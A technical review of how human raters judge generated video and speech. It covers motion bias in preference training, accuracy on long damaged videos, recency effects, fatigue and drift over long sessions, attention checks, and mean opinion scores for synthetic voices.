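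A better test would use real footage, which has no generation faults. Researchers could film the same action performed gently and vigorously, or film at a high frame rate and play the footage smoothly at different speeds. Raters could then choose between the clips, once with a prompt and once without. If they still chose the calmer clip, they could not be doing so to avoid generation faults.

### Matched motion and a label for every second

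Wu and colleagues' remedy is to compare clips that move in nearly the same way. They start from a real video, such as five seconds of a skateboarder, and make two noisy copies of it:

noisy copy = (1 − η) × real video + η × random noise

The random noise differs between the copies, but η (eta) is the same for both, between 0.65 and 0.8. The generator then removes the noise from each copy. The broad movement survives in the noisy copies, so both finished clips show roughly the same jump but differ in details such as the hands. If η were 1, nothing of the real video would remain, and the two clips would be independent, as they usually are.

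Using the same η for both clips matters. When the researchers tried different values, raters usually preferred the clip that stayed closer to the real video. The generator quickly learned to distinguish the preferred clips from the rejected ones, but its videos did not improve. The researchers suspect it was detecting statistical traces of the different noise levels.

Raters then compare the clips in one-second segments. In over 60% of pairs, each clip won at least one segment. Suppose clip A has better hands in seconds 1, 2 and 4, clip B is better in second 3, and second 5 is a tie. A single label for the whole pair would probably favor A, and the generator would also learn to imitate A's worse third second. With segment labels, it learns from A in three segments and from B in one, and it ignores the tie.

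The table shows the results on the two sets of prompts. Movement is the VBench score, and visual quality comes from VisionReward.

| Training pairs | Movement, first set | Movement, second set | Visual quality, first set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2 | 83.7 | 0.192 |
| Independent clips, one label per pair | 80.3 | 72.6 | 0.371 |
| Matched clips, one label per pair | 84.7 | 80.0 | 0.341 |
| Matched clips, one label per second | 85.4 | 84.7 | 0.376 |

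Matching the clips prevented all of the loss on the first set and about two thirds of it on the second. The prompts, rating procedure and training method stayed the same, so this is good evidence that differences in movement within pairs caused much of the loss. The test is imperfect because matched clips also take their layout from real footage and are less varied.

Matching had reduced visual quality, and segment labels restored it. The segment labels covered 10,000 pairs instead of 30,000, for about the same amount of rating work. To check whether raters were just more careful with short segments, Wu and colleagues combined each pair's segment labels into one majority label. The results were about the same as with ordinary whole-clip labels, so the benefit came from knowing which seconds were better.

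Another test helps to separate random error from a shared bias. When the researchers reversed 40% of the segment labels at random, visual quality fell from 0.376 to 0.250, but the VBench movement score fell only from 85.4 to 84.3. The movement score fell to 80.3 with independent clips and no added errors. Random errors weakened what the generator learned about quality, but it learned to make videos with less movement because still clips consistently won.

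Matched pairs do not show what raters think of movement, because the two clips in each pair have similar amounts of it. If viewers did prefer calmer clips, this method would discard that preference along with the unwanted effect of faults.

### Giving the reward model information about motion

Li and colleagues changed the reward model instead. They first checked whether their existing model had the information it needed by training a simple classifier on its internal features. The classifier could tell frozen clips from originals 96% of the time. For clips with each frame shown twice, its accuracy was only 53%, about the rate expected from guessing.

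They therefore subtracted each frame from the next and fed these differences into the reward model alongside the video. They trained the model to score the original clip above frozen or stuttering versions of it. To keep the model from rewarding any change between frames, they also trained it to score the original above a version in which every frame was shifted and rotated at random. Another term in the training loss kept the scores close to those of the earlier model, which was trained on human ratings.

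The new model ranked the original first for all 120 clips, and it agreed with the raters' majority on 90% of pairs with frames shown twice. With the same training but without the frame differences, it performed at chance on clips with frames shown twice. Without the randomly shifted versions, it could not tell real movement from shaking. When the researchers trained UniVideo on the new model's scores, movement changed by only 1% in clips that had real movement, whereas it fell by 61% under the composite.

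Other researchers adjust the training signal directly. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) uses six rewards, including one for the amount of movement, which is meant to stop the generator from producing static clips. Such a reward needs some safeguard against counting mere shaking as movement.

Yang and colleagues reduced the weight of the winning clip when it moved less than the losing clip, and their movement score recovered to 43.3. It is unclear why this worked, because their formula also increases the weight of the losing clip, which pushes the generator harder away from the one with more movement. They also used preference labels from a new reward model, which may explain part of the recovery.

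Matched pairs and motion input rely on different assumptions. With matched pairs, people still decide every label, and the method only prevents the reward model from using stillness as a shortcut. Li and colleagues' extra training pairs need no raters, because the original video is always labeled as better. That is reasonable in editing, where the source video shows how much movement there should be, but a text prompt such as "a woman by a lake" does not show this. The new reward model also scored the original above the smooth, slowed version in 95% of cases, but nobody has asked raters whether they agree.

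## Videos of minutes to hours: what raters watch and remember

Raters can usually pick the better of two long videos when they know what kind of fault to look for and the fault is easy to see. There is little evidence that they notice faults in a long video without such help. Few people watch every minute of two long videos closely, so raters' answers depend on which parts they watch and remember.

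Researchers use "long" for videos of very different lengths. *LoCoT2V-Bench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for long generated video, counts anything over ten seconds as long. *SLVMEval* (Matsuda, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) tested judgments of videos that averaged 19 minutes and ran to almost three hours.

### Damaged passages in long videos

Matsuda and colleagues measured human accuracy as a baseline for testing automatic judges. Generators could not yet reliably produce videos of this length, so the researchers took videos made by people and damaged a copy of each. Each video came with captions for its short clips, which the researchers joined to form its prompt.

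In each damaged copy, the researchers altered, moved or removed five clips and left the rest unchanged. They used ten kinds of damage, one per pair. The table shows how often raters picked the undamaged video and how many pairs remained after the researchers dropped those in which workers had not found the damage clear enough.

| What happened to the five clips | Raters were right | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
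| An object changed colour | 96.8% | 204 of 327 |
| Brightness inverted, contrast reduced | 96.5% | 282 of 446 |
| Picture frozen on one frame | 95.9% | 333 of 444 |
| Style changed, for example to an oil painting | 95.2% | 312 of 446 |
| Background replaced with a random landscape | 95.0% | 354 of 446 |
| Resolution halved, so the picture is blurred | 91.8% | 131 of 446 |
| Picture mirrored left to right | 88.2% | 236 of 435 |
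| An object erased | 86.6% | 100 of 375 |
| Clips moved to another point in the video | 86.6% | 285 of 444 |
| Clips removed | 84.7% | 235 of 430 |

Some of this damage is obvious. The second row was meant to test visual appeal, but the setting that lowered the contrast also swapped light and dark, as in a photographic negative.

### What raters knew and what they had to watch

The raters were workers on a Japanese crowdsourcing site. They saw the prompt and the two videos side by side, and could jump to any point and replay it. The instructions asked them to watch both videos, but also named the quality to judge and defined it. For blurred clips, the definition of poor quality listed blur, shaking, noise, low resolution and distorted outlines. For frozen clips, a video counted as worse if it was too static or too erratic for its description.

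After choosing a video, each worker saw the intended answer and said whether the damage had clearly worked in all the clips, worked only partly or weakly, or failed everywhere. The buttons for this second answer stayed locked until the worker moved the playhead to the damaged passage and confirmed that they had checked it. The lock made workers look at the damage when they assessed it, but they could still choose a video without watching either one in full.

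The pay suggests that the researchers did not expect workers to watch the videos in full. They paid 408,520 yen for 3,793 tasks, or about 108 yen each, which they say was above Japan's average minimum wage. At about 1,100 yen an hour, 108 yen pays for roughly six minutes. Two average videos last 38 minutes, or 19 if both play at once, so many workers probably skipped through them.

### What the filter removed

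Five workers assessed the damage in each pair. Matsuda and colleagues kept a pair only if no worker said the damage had failed everywhere and more workers chose "clearly worked" than "partly or weakly".

The first rule removed more pairs for blurring than for any other kind of damage, because at least one worker saw no successful damage in 243 of the 446 pairs. The second rule removed another 72, leaving 131. The workers already knew what was supposed to be wrong and where to find it. If they voted independently, a 15% chance of each one seeing no blur would be enough to explain the 243 removals. The same calculation gives under 4% for replaced backgrounds, so carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the result for blurring. Some of the blur was probably too faint to see, especially on a small screen.

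The 91.8% accuracy for blurred clips therefore applies to fewer than a third of the original pairs. If raters had guessed on all the dropped pairs, their overall accuracy would have been 62% for blurred clips, 60% for erased objects and 86% for replaced backgrounds. These figures are probably too low, because one vote could remove a pair that the other four workers had judged correctly.

The filter may also have removed wrong choices directly. A worker who picked the damaged video and then saw the intended answer had a reason to say that the damage had failed, and that vote removed both the pair and the mistake. The accuracy figures seem to come from the same five workers, since 86.6% of 100 pairs is not a whole number, so the figure must be an average over several answers per pair.

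Matsuda and colleagues also excluded 227 workers who answered very fast, often disagreed with the others on easy pairs, or were rarely right. These checks remove people who click at random, but can remove people who honestly overlook faults too.

This setup suits a test of automatic judges, which needs pairs with a clear right answer, but it does not show that raters notice faults unprompted. Someone comparing two generated films doesn't know whether to look for blur, a missing scene or a jacket that changes colour. The test pairs were also identical outside the damaged passages, so raters could get the answer from almost any visible difference, whereas two generated films differ throughout.

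A direct test would show the unfiltered pairs to two groups and ask both which video is better, but tell only one group which quality to judge. The difference between the groups would show how much the hint helps. Asking the group that wasn't told what they noticed would also show how many found the fault and how many guessed.

### Missing and reordered passages

Raters were wrong about 14% of the time on pairs with missing or out-of-order clips, compared with 5% on pairs with damaged picture quality (contrast, blur, style or background).

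A rater can see from a single frame that a clip has turned into an oil painting, but can notice a missing scene only if they know from the other video or the prompt that it should be there. The prompts averaged about 57,900 characters, or roughly 10,000 English words, which takes over half an hour to read. Workers also got a machine translation into Japanese.

Raters may find it harder to check a video against its prompt than to follow events over time. An erased object or a mirrored picture shows in a single frame, but a rater may see nothing wrong without reading in the prompt that a lamp stood on the left. Accuracy on these errors was almost as low as on moved clips. Frozen clips take a few seconds to recognise, yet raters were right on 95.9% of them. The studies of reward models and motion lacked human evidence on frozen video, and this result provides some, although these raters were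 told to mark down video that was too static.

Even the 84.7% for removed clips may overstate how much raters noticed. Removing clips shortens a video, so if the player displayed running times, a rater could pick the longer video without noticing what was missing.

Accuracy also fell with video length for five of the ten kinds of damage: reduced contrast, blur, freezing, mirroring and removal. The correlations for these five were between −0.38 and −0.46, and the other five showed no clear trend. Matsuda and colleagues call the decline weak and human performance relatively stable. The correlations are based on the order of groups of videos, so they don't show how much accuracy fell.

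Some decline is likely because every video had five damaged clips, regardless of its length. If each clip lasts ten seconds and a rater looks at 20 random moments, the rater has a 59% chance of seeing damage at least once in a 19-minute video, but only a 9% chance in the longest one. The raters did better than such random sampling would predict, so many of them probably watched for longer than six minutes or had some hint of where to look.

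### Ten-second stories that take minutes to judge

Judging a story can take a long time even when the video is short. In *NarrLV*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested how well video generators follow prompts with up to six events. In one prompt, a sea turtle sinks towards a coral, rests on it and then swims up. The clips lasted about 4 to 12 seconds, but raters spent three to six minutes on each.

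The raters were graduate students with a background in computer vision and training for the task. Three of them compared each of 600 pairs, answering separate questions about the scene and objects, the events, and the transitions between events. The last row of the table gives the results expected if raters chose at random among three equally likely options.

| Question | All three agree | Two agree | Three different answers |
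|---|---|---|---|
| Scene and objects | 158 | 361 | 81 |
| Events | 226 | 305 | 69 |
| Transitions between events | 218 | 309 | 73 |
| Random answers | 67 | 400 | 133 |

Two raters agreed about 46% of the time on the scene and objects, 55% on the events and 54% on the transitions. With three equally common options, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.20, 0.32 and 0.30. Raters agreed least on the scene and objects, which seems the simplest question, perhaps because both clips often showed the right ones and differed only slightly.

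The crowd workers in *SLVMEval* were right far more often than Feng and colleagues' raters, even though their videos were a hundred times longer. This was because each *SLVMEval* pair had one damaged video and the researchers had removed the unclear cases, whereas Feng and colleagues compared real outputs of different generators, and neither clip had to be better. Length is therefore a poor guide to how hard a comparison is unless the differences are equally obvious.

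Feng and colleagues tested their automatic score only on pairs where at least two of the three raters gave the same answer. The score matched the raters on about 80% of the unanimous pairs, but on only 63% to 67% of the pairs where two agreed.

If a 12-second clip takes three minutes to judge, a 19-minute video would take almost five hours at the same rate. The time probably doesn't grow that steeply, since raters spend part of those three minutes reading the prompt and answering the questions. Still, six minutes is very little time to check whether every event in two such videos happened in the right order.

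### Showing raters only the key moments

Researchers can save time by showing raters only the relevant parts of long videos. Islam and Song (2026) did this in *PlaylistEval*, a study of AI judges that work with playlists of about 100 hours. Raters compared two written answers to a question about the videos. Each question required evidence from two segments of up to half an hour, and the answers differed in visual details, such as the temperature on a thermometer.

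An AI model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, searched both segments for moments relevant to the question or to a sentence of the reference answer. Raters saw 30-second excerpts containing those moments, with the differences between the two answers highlighted. They had to choose one answer and explain why in at least 20 words. The median time per task was 7 to 11 minutes, depending on the rater.

Three raters judged each of 152 pairs. They chose the intended answer in 93.0% of their 456 judgments, and alpha was 0.781. A majority rejected the intended answer for only five pairs.

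Raters could check whether the excerpts supported an answer, but not whether Qwen had chosen the right excerpts. Qwen searched for evidence behind the reference answer, so raters might not see a scene that supported a different one. Qwen also helped select the pairs, because Islam and Song kept a set of wrong answers only if Qwen could rank them in the intended order from the video. The raters' high agreement is therefore partly agreement with Qwen about evidence it had picked.

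Finding the evidence can be harder than judging it. Islam and Song examined 100 pairs that their four strongest AI judges got wrong. In about 61% of them, the search missed the deciding moment, and in another 15% it found the right excerpt but sampled the wrong frames. The judges misread a visible detail in only about 6%. The search for the raters' excerpts used a different model and covered two segments rather than 100 hours, so those excerpts were probably more complete.

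Excerpts work well for questions that raters can answer from a few moments of video. They work less well for choosing between two generated films, where the main fault may be that the hero's face slowly changes, a scene repeats or the story doesn't develop. A rater who sees only the best-matching moments can't judge the pace and may not notice that a scene is missing.

### How people sum up a video that changes

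Raters who watch a whole video have to sum it up in a single answer, and they give more weight to what they saw last, which is called a recency effect. Aldridge and colleagues (1995) had people rate 30-second television clips with compression faults. Ratings differed by about half a point on a five-point scale depending on whether the same fault came in the first or the last ten seconds.

*Instantaneous and Overall Judgements for Time-Varying Speech Quality* (2001) found the same pattern in sound. Listeners' overall ratings of speech depended on when its quality dropped or improved. Listeners who rated the speech as it played took about 10 seconds to respond fully to a large drop in quality, but about 30 seconds to respond to an improvement. A short fault can therefore lower a rating for some time after it ends.

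Hamberg and de Ridder, in *Time-varying Image Quality*, tried to predict overall ratings from ratings that people gave continuously during a three-minute video. Their model gives each moment a weight that shrinks exponentially with its distance from the end. It also uses a non-linear average, which counts severe faults more heavily than an ordinary average does. For example, if severity is squared before averaging, one second at severity 4 counts as much as 16 seconds at severity 1, rather than the 4 seconds it would equal in an ordinary average.

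A recency effect that is small in a short clip could be very large in a long one. Suppose a moment's weight in a viewer's rating halves for every two minutes between that moment and the end. In a 30-second clip, the last ten seconds get 35% of the total weight and the first ten get 31%. In a 19-minute video, the last minute gets 29% and the first gets less than 0.1%. Memory is unlikely to work this way over 19 minutes, since people remember a striking opening, but the example shows why results from short clips can't simply be extended to long ones.

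Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, found that the length of a film clip had only a small effect on how people judged it afterwards. They showed pleasant and unpleasant clips of different lengths to 32 people, who rated their feelings during each clip and gave an overall rating afterwards. In a second study, 96 people ranked the same clips, some from memory and others after learning of the task in advance.

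Fredrickson and Kahneman's explanation is that people average a few remembered moments instead of adding up the whole experience. In the best-known version, the peak–end rule, the most intense moment and the last one count most. These studies were about feelings, but Hands and Avons (2001), in *Recency and duration neglect in subjective assessment of television picture quality*, found both recency and neglect of duration when people judged intermittent faults in a television picture.

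In generated video, a face that melts for one second could therefore lower a clip's rating about as much as one that melts for five. Raters could also prefer a generator whose videos start badly and recover to one whose videos get worse towards the end, even if both have the same number of faults.

Whether this is a bias depends on what the judgment is for. If developers want to know which video people will remember as better, the ending should count for more. If they want to know how often a generator makes mistakes, they need judgments made during viewing or separate labels for each segment, like the one-second labels used for training on motion.

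### Clips from 1.5 to 10 seconds

Short clips are easier to remember, but they give raters less time to notice faults. Mercer Moss, Wang and colleagues (2016) tested clips of 1.5, 3, 5, 7 and 10 seconds in *On the Optimal Presentation Duration for Subjective Video Quality Assessment*. Twenty-four students watched an original clip and a compressed or blurred version one after the other, in random order, and scored both on a continuous scale from bad to excellent.

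The researchers call the average gap between the two scores "accuracy". A wider gap means viewers marked the damaged clip down more, but not necessarily that more of them could tell which clip was damaged.

The gap grew with clip length up to 7 seconds and shrank slightly at 10, but the differences were small. Only the 1.5-second clips were clearly worse than the 5-, 7- and 10-second clips, which did not differ significantly from each other. Length mattered most for moderate compression and made no significant difference for the two strongest kinds of damage, which viewers could see almost at once.

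The gap kept growing up to 10 seconds in only one of the four scenes, a shot of bottles and cans. Mercer Moss and colleagues point out that the camera had stopped moving by the last three seconds, which made damage to the text easier to see, and suggest that viewers may have given those seconds extra weight. This explanation fits the recency effect, but it remains a guess with only four scenes.

Half of the students said 5 seconds was the shortest length at which they felt confident, and none said 10. Mercer Moss and colleagues recommend 5-second clips for this kind of test if the scene stays much the same throughout. The recommendation doesn't apply to a generated story, where the fault may be that the second event never happens.

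Much longer clips may make viewers more lenient. In a 2012 study reviewed by Mercer Moss and colleagues, Fröhlich, Egger and colleagues compared ratings of clips lasting 10 to 30 seconds with ratings of clips lasting one to four minutes. The longer clips got higher scores, especially when the picture quality was good. The researchers suggest that viewers become absorbed in the content and pay less attention to the picture. A good story could therefore hide visual faults when raters compare generated videos several minutes long. That doesn't matter if raters are asked which video they would rather watch, but it would make their answers a poor measure of picture quality.

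## Long rating sessions: fatigue, drift and order

People feel tired before their ratings become measurably worse. In the few experiments on long sessions, ratings stayed reliable for up to 90 minutes, though scores sometimes drifted slightly up or down. Almost none of this evidence comes from generated media, where one rater may judge hundreds of similar clips, each only a few seconds long.

### Feeling tired, changing answers and shifting standards

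A long session can make raters feel tired, make their answers less consistent, or shift the standard they judge by, and each can happen without the others. A rater may become more lenient without noticing or feeling tired, and feeling tired may not change a rater's scores.

Researchers usually measure tiredness by asking people how they feel. To measure consistency, they show the same item again and count how often the answer changes. For example, in *AGH/NTIA*, Pinson and Janowski had the same people rate identical video clips three or six times. To see how a long session affects consistency, researchers need to repeat items both early and late in it. If raters' standards shift during the session, the average score will trend up or down from the first item to the last. Such a trend is evidence of a shift only if the order is random, because otherwise the later items may be better.

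In an experiment by Pérez and colleagues, raters scored the same clips in ten rounds. Their answers about tiredness, focus and confidence changed only slightly over the rounds. The raters became more consistent at first, and from the third round on everyone repeated at least half of their previous scores. Scores also fell slightly, and the published averages imply that those in the last three rounds were about 0.14 points lower than in the first on the five-point scale. One person's scores fell much further, from 0.1 points above the group's average to 0.6 below it.

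The researchers don't know why scores fell, but people seemed to become more critical of videos they had already seen many times. The rounds were usually days apart, so the experiment is better evidence about familiarity than about one long sitting. It also shows that fatigue is hard to isolate, because practice makes raters more consistent while fatigue may make them less so. If the two effects cancel out, early and late answers look equally consistent.

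### Ninety minutes of testing in Vienna

*The Impact of Test Duration on User Fatigue and Reliability* (Schatz, Egger and Masuch, 2012) is the most direct test of the effects of session length. It draws on three laboratory studies in which people rated the quality of audio, video and web browsing under different network conditions. The researchers measured fatigue with a questionnaire, blink rate and an electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity.

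People showed measurable signs of fatigue after 90 minutes of active testing but still gave reliable ratings. Schatz and colleagues recommend staying within that time in comparable experiments.

Comparing generated clips may be more tiring than the Vienna sessions, which mixed several kinds of task and so were probably less monotonous than a long run of near-identical choices. A poor connection can also cause obvious faults, such as a video that stops playing, whereas clips from two good generators may differ only in how a hand moves. Ratings can also stay reliable while all the raters' standards shift in the same direction.

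An experiment with school-style tests also suggests that tired people don't necessarily do worse work. In *Test length and cognitive fatigue* (2009), 239 first-year university students each took three versions of the SAT, the American college admission test, lasting 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 hours. The researchers balanced the order across students. Students reported more fatigue the longer they worked, but on average they performed better in the two longer sessions than in the shortest one. Their personality, interests and motivation were better predictors of their fatigue than test length was.

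Taking a test and rating clips both demand long concentration. But test questions have right answers, and students who care about their results have a reason to fight their tiredness. A rater choosing between two acceptable clips can't tell whether they are doing badly, and may lose little by choosing quickly. A rater's standard can also shift during a session, which can't happen with an answer key. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can perform better while feeling worse, but weak evidence that raters could work for five hours without harm.

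### Scores that rise towards the end

Listeners' standards can shift during a single long test. Schwarz, Lemaitre and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Test Duration in Subjective Listening Tests*, analysed ratings of several algorithms that synthesise environmental sound textures, which are continuous sounds such as rain or wind. Scores rose slightly towards the end, by more than chance would explain. A second test, with recordings of wind noise inside cars, showed a similar effect.

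Schwarz and colleagues suggest that listeners got used to the artefacts, the unnatural traces that an algorithm leaves in a sound. This is plausible because Pike, Brookes and Mason (2013) found that listeners become less sensitive over time to timbre, the quality that makes a violin sound different from a flute on the same note. Their experiment showed a change in how listeners heard the sounds, not just in how they answered, but it could not determine whether the cause was memory, attention, or the same process that lets people ignore the acoustics of a room.

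Habituation of this kind can change a ranking. Suppose one algorithm leaves a faint metallic ring in its rain and another makes its rain sound muffled. If listeners stop noticing the ring after half an hour but still notice the muffling, later ratings will favor the first algorithm. All listeners may adapt in the same way, in which case adding more listeners doesn't help. Shorter sessions do help, although a developer might prefer the later ratings if the product is meant for hours of listening.

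Scores drifted upward in the sound tests, while people who rated the same video clips ten times became more critical. The two experiments differ in too many ways to explain why the drift differed, but the results rule out applying the same correction to every test, such as subtracting a tenth of a point from all late scores.

### How long a session should last

International recommendations set limits much shorter than 90 minutes. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2023) limits sessions for rating television pictures to half an hour. It gives no reason for that figure, but it tells organisers to order the clips so that the effects of tiredness and adaptation balance out between sessions. The first session should begin with about five dummy clips, whose scores the organisers discard, to give raters' opinions time to settle. Later sessions need about three.

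For sound, ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015) limits sessions to 20 to 30 minutes and 10 to 15 trials. The stated reason is that fatigue could seriously interfere with the validity of the judgments. Listeners should then rest for at least as long as the session lasted. An older recommendation, ITU (1990), allowed only 15 to 20 minutes without a break, followed by a rest of about the same length.

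The Vienna result is consistent with these limits because they apply to a single session, and its 90 minutes are the total time spent on active testing. A listener could also do 90 minutes of work under the 2015 rules, but would need at least two and a half hours, including the rests.

Developers who need hundreds of thousands of labels are unlikely to follow the limit on trials per session, which is meant for experts who listen for barely audible faults. At 15 trials per session, a listener would need 14 sessions to judge 200 pairs. The time limit and the rests would be easier to adopt.

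### Order and the moment of judgment

Drift does the most damage when all raters see the items in the same order. Suppose scores rise steadily by 0.3 points over a session, and every rater sees generator A's clips in the first half and generator B's in the second. Drift alone then adds 0.15 points to B's average relative to A's. That is more than the gap in *PhyGround*, a 2026 benchmark, between the fifth of eight video generators (2.70) and the eighth (2.56).

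If each rater gets a different random order, each generator's clips come early for some raters and late for others. The steady rise then adds some random error but doesn't favour any generator. According to the 2015 listening recommendation, if everyone hears the same sequence, organisers can't tell whether the sequence or the sound quality produced the scores.

A music competition can't use this remedy, because every juror hears the musicians in the same order. Drawing that order at random gives each musician an equal chance of a good slot, but if the jury becomes more generous during the evening, the late performers still benefit. A larger jury doesn't help, and the effect averages out only over many competitions. The random draw is useful to researchers because it assigns positions regardless of talent. If late performers place higher year after year, talent can't be the explanation.

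Pairwise comparison corrects for raters becoming more lenient during a session, but not for raters becoming less sensitive. A listener who no longer hears the metallic ring in one of two recordings will call them equal or choose between them on some other basis, such as loudness.

Organisers can also correct ratings afterwards. When a listening test uses a scale without labels at its intermediate points, ITU requires them to adjust each score for the rater and the session:

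adjusted score = (score − rater's session mean) / rater's session spread × panel's session spread + panel's session mean

The spread is the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose a rater averages 3.0 in the first session and 3.4 in the second, while the whole panel averages 3.2 in both, and all the spreads are equal. A score of 4 from this rater becomes 4.2 in the first session and 3.8 in the second, which removes the rater's drift. The correction assumes that the rater and the panel judged comparable items.

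If the whole panel's average rises from 3.2 to 3.6 along with the rater's, the formula changes a score of 4 to 4.2 in both sessions, so it doesn't remove the shared rise. It also can't correct drift within a session, because it uses one average for the whole session.

### A dozen videos per rater

In *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid these problems by giving each person few videos to rate. They recruited 459 people through universities, most of them for optional course credit, to judge whether generated videos obey physical laws, such as whether an unsupported ball falls. Each person rated about 12.6 videos on average, which they compare with 128 per rater in WorldModelBench and 1,700 in VideoPhy-2, two earlier benchmarks of the same kind.

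Each rater scored a random selection of videos in random order, on a desktop computer, without knowing which generator had made them. They had to watch each video at least once, then score it from 1 to 5 on three general qualities and two to four physical laws, so a dozen videos meant about 80 scores. The task was still short. At a minute per video, twice what Lin and colleagues consider the realistic minimum, the average rater would finish in about 13 minutes. At that pace, 1,700 videos would take 28 hours.

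Afterwards, the researchers looked for careless raters using four signals:

- scores that hardly varied across all videos;
- identical scores for every quality within each video;
- scores that differed from other raters' by more than 1.8 points on average;
- viewing behaviour, such as a median of under 30 seconds on the page or no record of playing any video.

Viewing behaviour alone was never enough to exclude anyone, because some careful people work fast and the play counter sometimes failed. Disagreement with other raters wasn't enough either. The 2015 listening recommendation goes further, calling it "never justifiable" to exclude listeners for deviating from the average result, and advises testing whether they can hear the differences instead.

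The checks removed 107 of the 459 raters, or 23%. This changed the generators' average scores by about 0.06 points, whereas removing 20% to 30% of raters at random changed them by 0.02 to 0.03. The excluded raters had therefore scored differently from the rest, though the effect was small. When Lin and colleagues split the remaining 352 raters into random halves, the halves ranked the eight generators in nearly the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.93. Two raters who compared videos from the same prompt preferred the same one 73% of the time, excluding ties.

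Haste probably caused few of the remaining errors. Raters spent the most time on the videos they disagreed about most, which makes it unlikely that many of them skipped difficult items. A few raters, however, gave identical scores for every quality more often on those videos.

The study kept the workload short to prevent fatigue and had no group with a long workload for comparison, so its good results don't show how much worse the ratings would have been after 128 or 1,700 videos. Having many raters also makes average scores more reliable, whatever the workload. In a simulation, the average scores from panels of 20 randomly chosen raters differed from the full panel's by about 0.2 points.

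### Attention checks and the tired but willing rater

Attention checks catch raters who don't look, but rarely those who look less carefully as they tire, because the answers are obvious even to a tired person.

The *WBench* study requires raters to get at least 85% of checks right. If 5% of items are checks, a rater who judges 200 pairs sees 10 checks and must get at least 9 right. Suppose a fresh rater gets 99% of checks right and picks the better clip in 82% of ordinary pairs, while a tired rater gets 97% of checks right but picks the better clip in only 65% of ordinary pairs.

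| Rater | Chance of passing the checks |
|---|---|
| Fresh throughout | 99.6% |
| Tired but trying throughout | 97% |
| Fresh, but clicks at random in the last fifth | 71% |
| Clicks at random throughout | 1% |

The tired rater almost always passes the checks, even though their labels have become much worse. Most raters who stop trying near the end also pass, because only two of the ten checks come that late. Scoring the last part of the session separately would catch more of them, but it would require more checks. Adding checks would not reveal a shifted standard, however many were added, because a rater who has become more lenient can still tell which of two clips is plainly broken.

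The signals in *PhyGround* can also miss fatigue and drift. A tired but willing rater still plays every video, stays on the page for a minute and gives varied scores. A drift of 0.3 points is far below the 1.8-point difference that counts as extreme.

Repeated items can reveal when raters become less careful. If errors are independent, a rater who is right 82% of the time gives the same answer to a repeated pair 70% of the time, and one who is right 65% of the time does so 55% of the time. With 20 repeated pairs, that is about 14 matching answers compared with 11, a difference that could easily be chance for one rater but would be clear with 50 raters. For television tests, the ITU recommends repeating some items from session to session. But raters may remember their earlier answers and repeat them, which would hide some of the decline.

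There is still very little direct evidence on fatigue in comparisons of generated media. The sound-texture test used synthesised material, but its listeners rated sounds instead of choosing between two. The Vienna studies and the repeated video ratings concerned other kinds of media quality, and *PhyGround* kept its sessions short.

Developers could copy a study design from language testing. In *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters*, 72 raters scored about 14,000 recorded answers from a test of spoken English under four schedules that varied the hours worked per day and the time worked without a break. With generated clips, researchers could assign raters to schedules at random, show them all the same pairs in different orders, and repeat some pairs early and late. They could then measure whether tired raters make more random errors or rely more on a noticeable cue such as brightness.

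## Synthetic speech: agreement on which voice sounds natural

Two listeners comparing good synthetic voices agree on which sounds more natural about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as two raters agree on images from similar generators. Other speech studies report nearly perfect agreement, but their recordings differed much more in quality, and their raters seem to have been unusually consistent.

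### What "natural" covers

Older synthetic voices buzzed or ran words together, and almost anyone could rank them. Current voices differ in smaller ways, such as a pause that is slightly too long or stress on the wrong word. Listeners also have to decide which differences matter. In *SpeechJudge*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) told raters that natural speech is clear and free of robotic tones, has expressive intonation and a reasonable rhythm, and stresses the right words. They told raters to ignore minor errors in single words unless there were many.

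These criteria can conflict, for example when one voice is clean but flat and another is lively but has a faint hiss. Zhang and colleagues' reward model made many of its remaining mistakes on such pairs.

In *GSRM*, Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (2026) asked raters how human the speech sounded overall, and also about its expressiveness, intonation, pacing, fillers such as "uh", and mispronunciation. The overall score was most closely related to intonation and pacing, and least to fillers and mispronunciation.

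Zhang and colleagues paired 500 recordings by two voice actors with commercial clones of the same sentences, and counted the human recording as more natural in every pair. Two detectors of synthetic speech picked the human recording in about 99% of pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general AI model, did so in 51%. But no listeners judged the pairs, and detectors may rely on traces that people can't hear, so the detectors' success doesn't show that the clones sounded less natural.

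### Problems with mean opinion scores

Speech researchers usually measure naturalness with a mean opinion score. *TTSDS2* (Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell, 2025) shows that these scores mean little outside the test that produced them. It examined 20 voice-cloning systems released between 2022 and 2024. In their developers' own listening tests, three had scored about as well as human recordings and four had scored better.

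Minixhofer and colleagues then had 200 native English speakers rate all 20 systems in one study. None of the systems matched the human recordings, which averaged 3.70 out of 5. The best system, E2-TTS, averaged 3.41. The developers had used different listeners, questions and recordings, any of which can change a score.

A score also depends on the other samples in the test. Listeners tend to use most of the scale whatever they hear, a tendency speech researchers call range-equalising bias. For example, a voice that scores 4.0 in a test with several robotic voices might score 3.3 with the same recordings if the other voices were excellent. The earlier television tests had the same problem.

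In Minixhofer and colleagues' study, every page of five samples included a human recording, which gave listeners a common reference for the top of the scale. The other four samples came from randomly chosen systems, whose average ratings ranged from 1.98 to 3.41. Testing all the systems together also makes their ranking fairer.

Even the score for human speech depends on which recordings are rated. The average of 3.70 may be low because the recordings included noisy audiobooks, YouTube videos and children talking to a virtual tutor. A synthetic voice that scores 3.8 in another study therefore doesn't necessarily sound more natural than human speech.

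The same listeners compared each system directly with human recordings, on a scale from −3 to 3. Vevo scored highest, at 0.08 (margin of error 0.18), so listeners considered it about as natural as the recordings. E2-TTS scored −0.23. The question format affected both which system ranked first and whether any system matched human speech.

A mean opinion score also treats the step from "bad" to "poor" as equal to the step from "good" to "excellent". It doesn't show what listeners disliked, so a voice with the wrong accent and one with clumsy pauses can get the same score.

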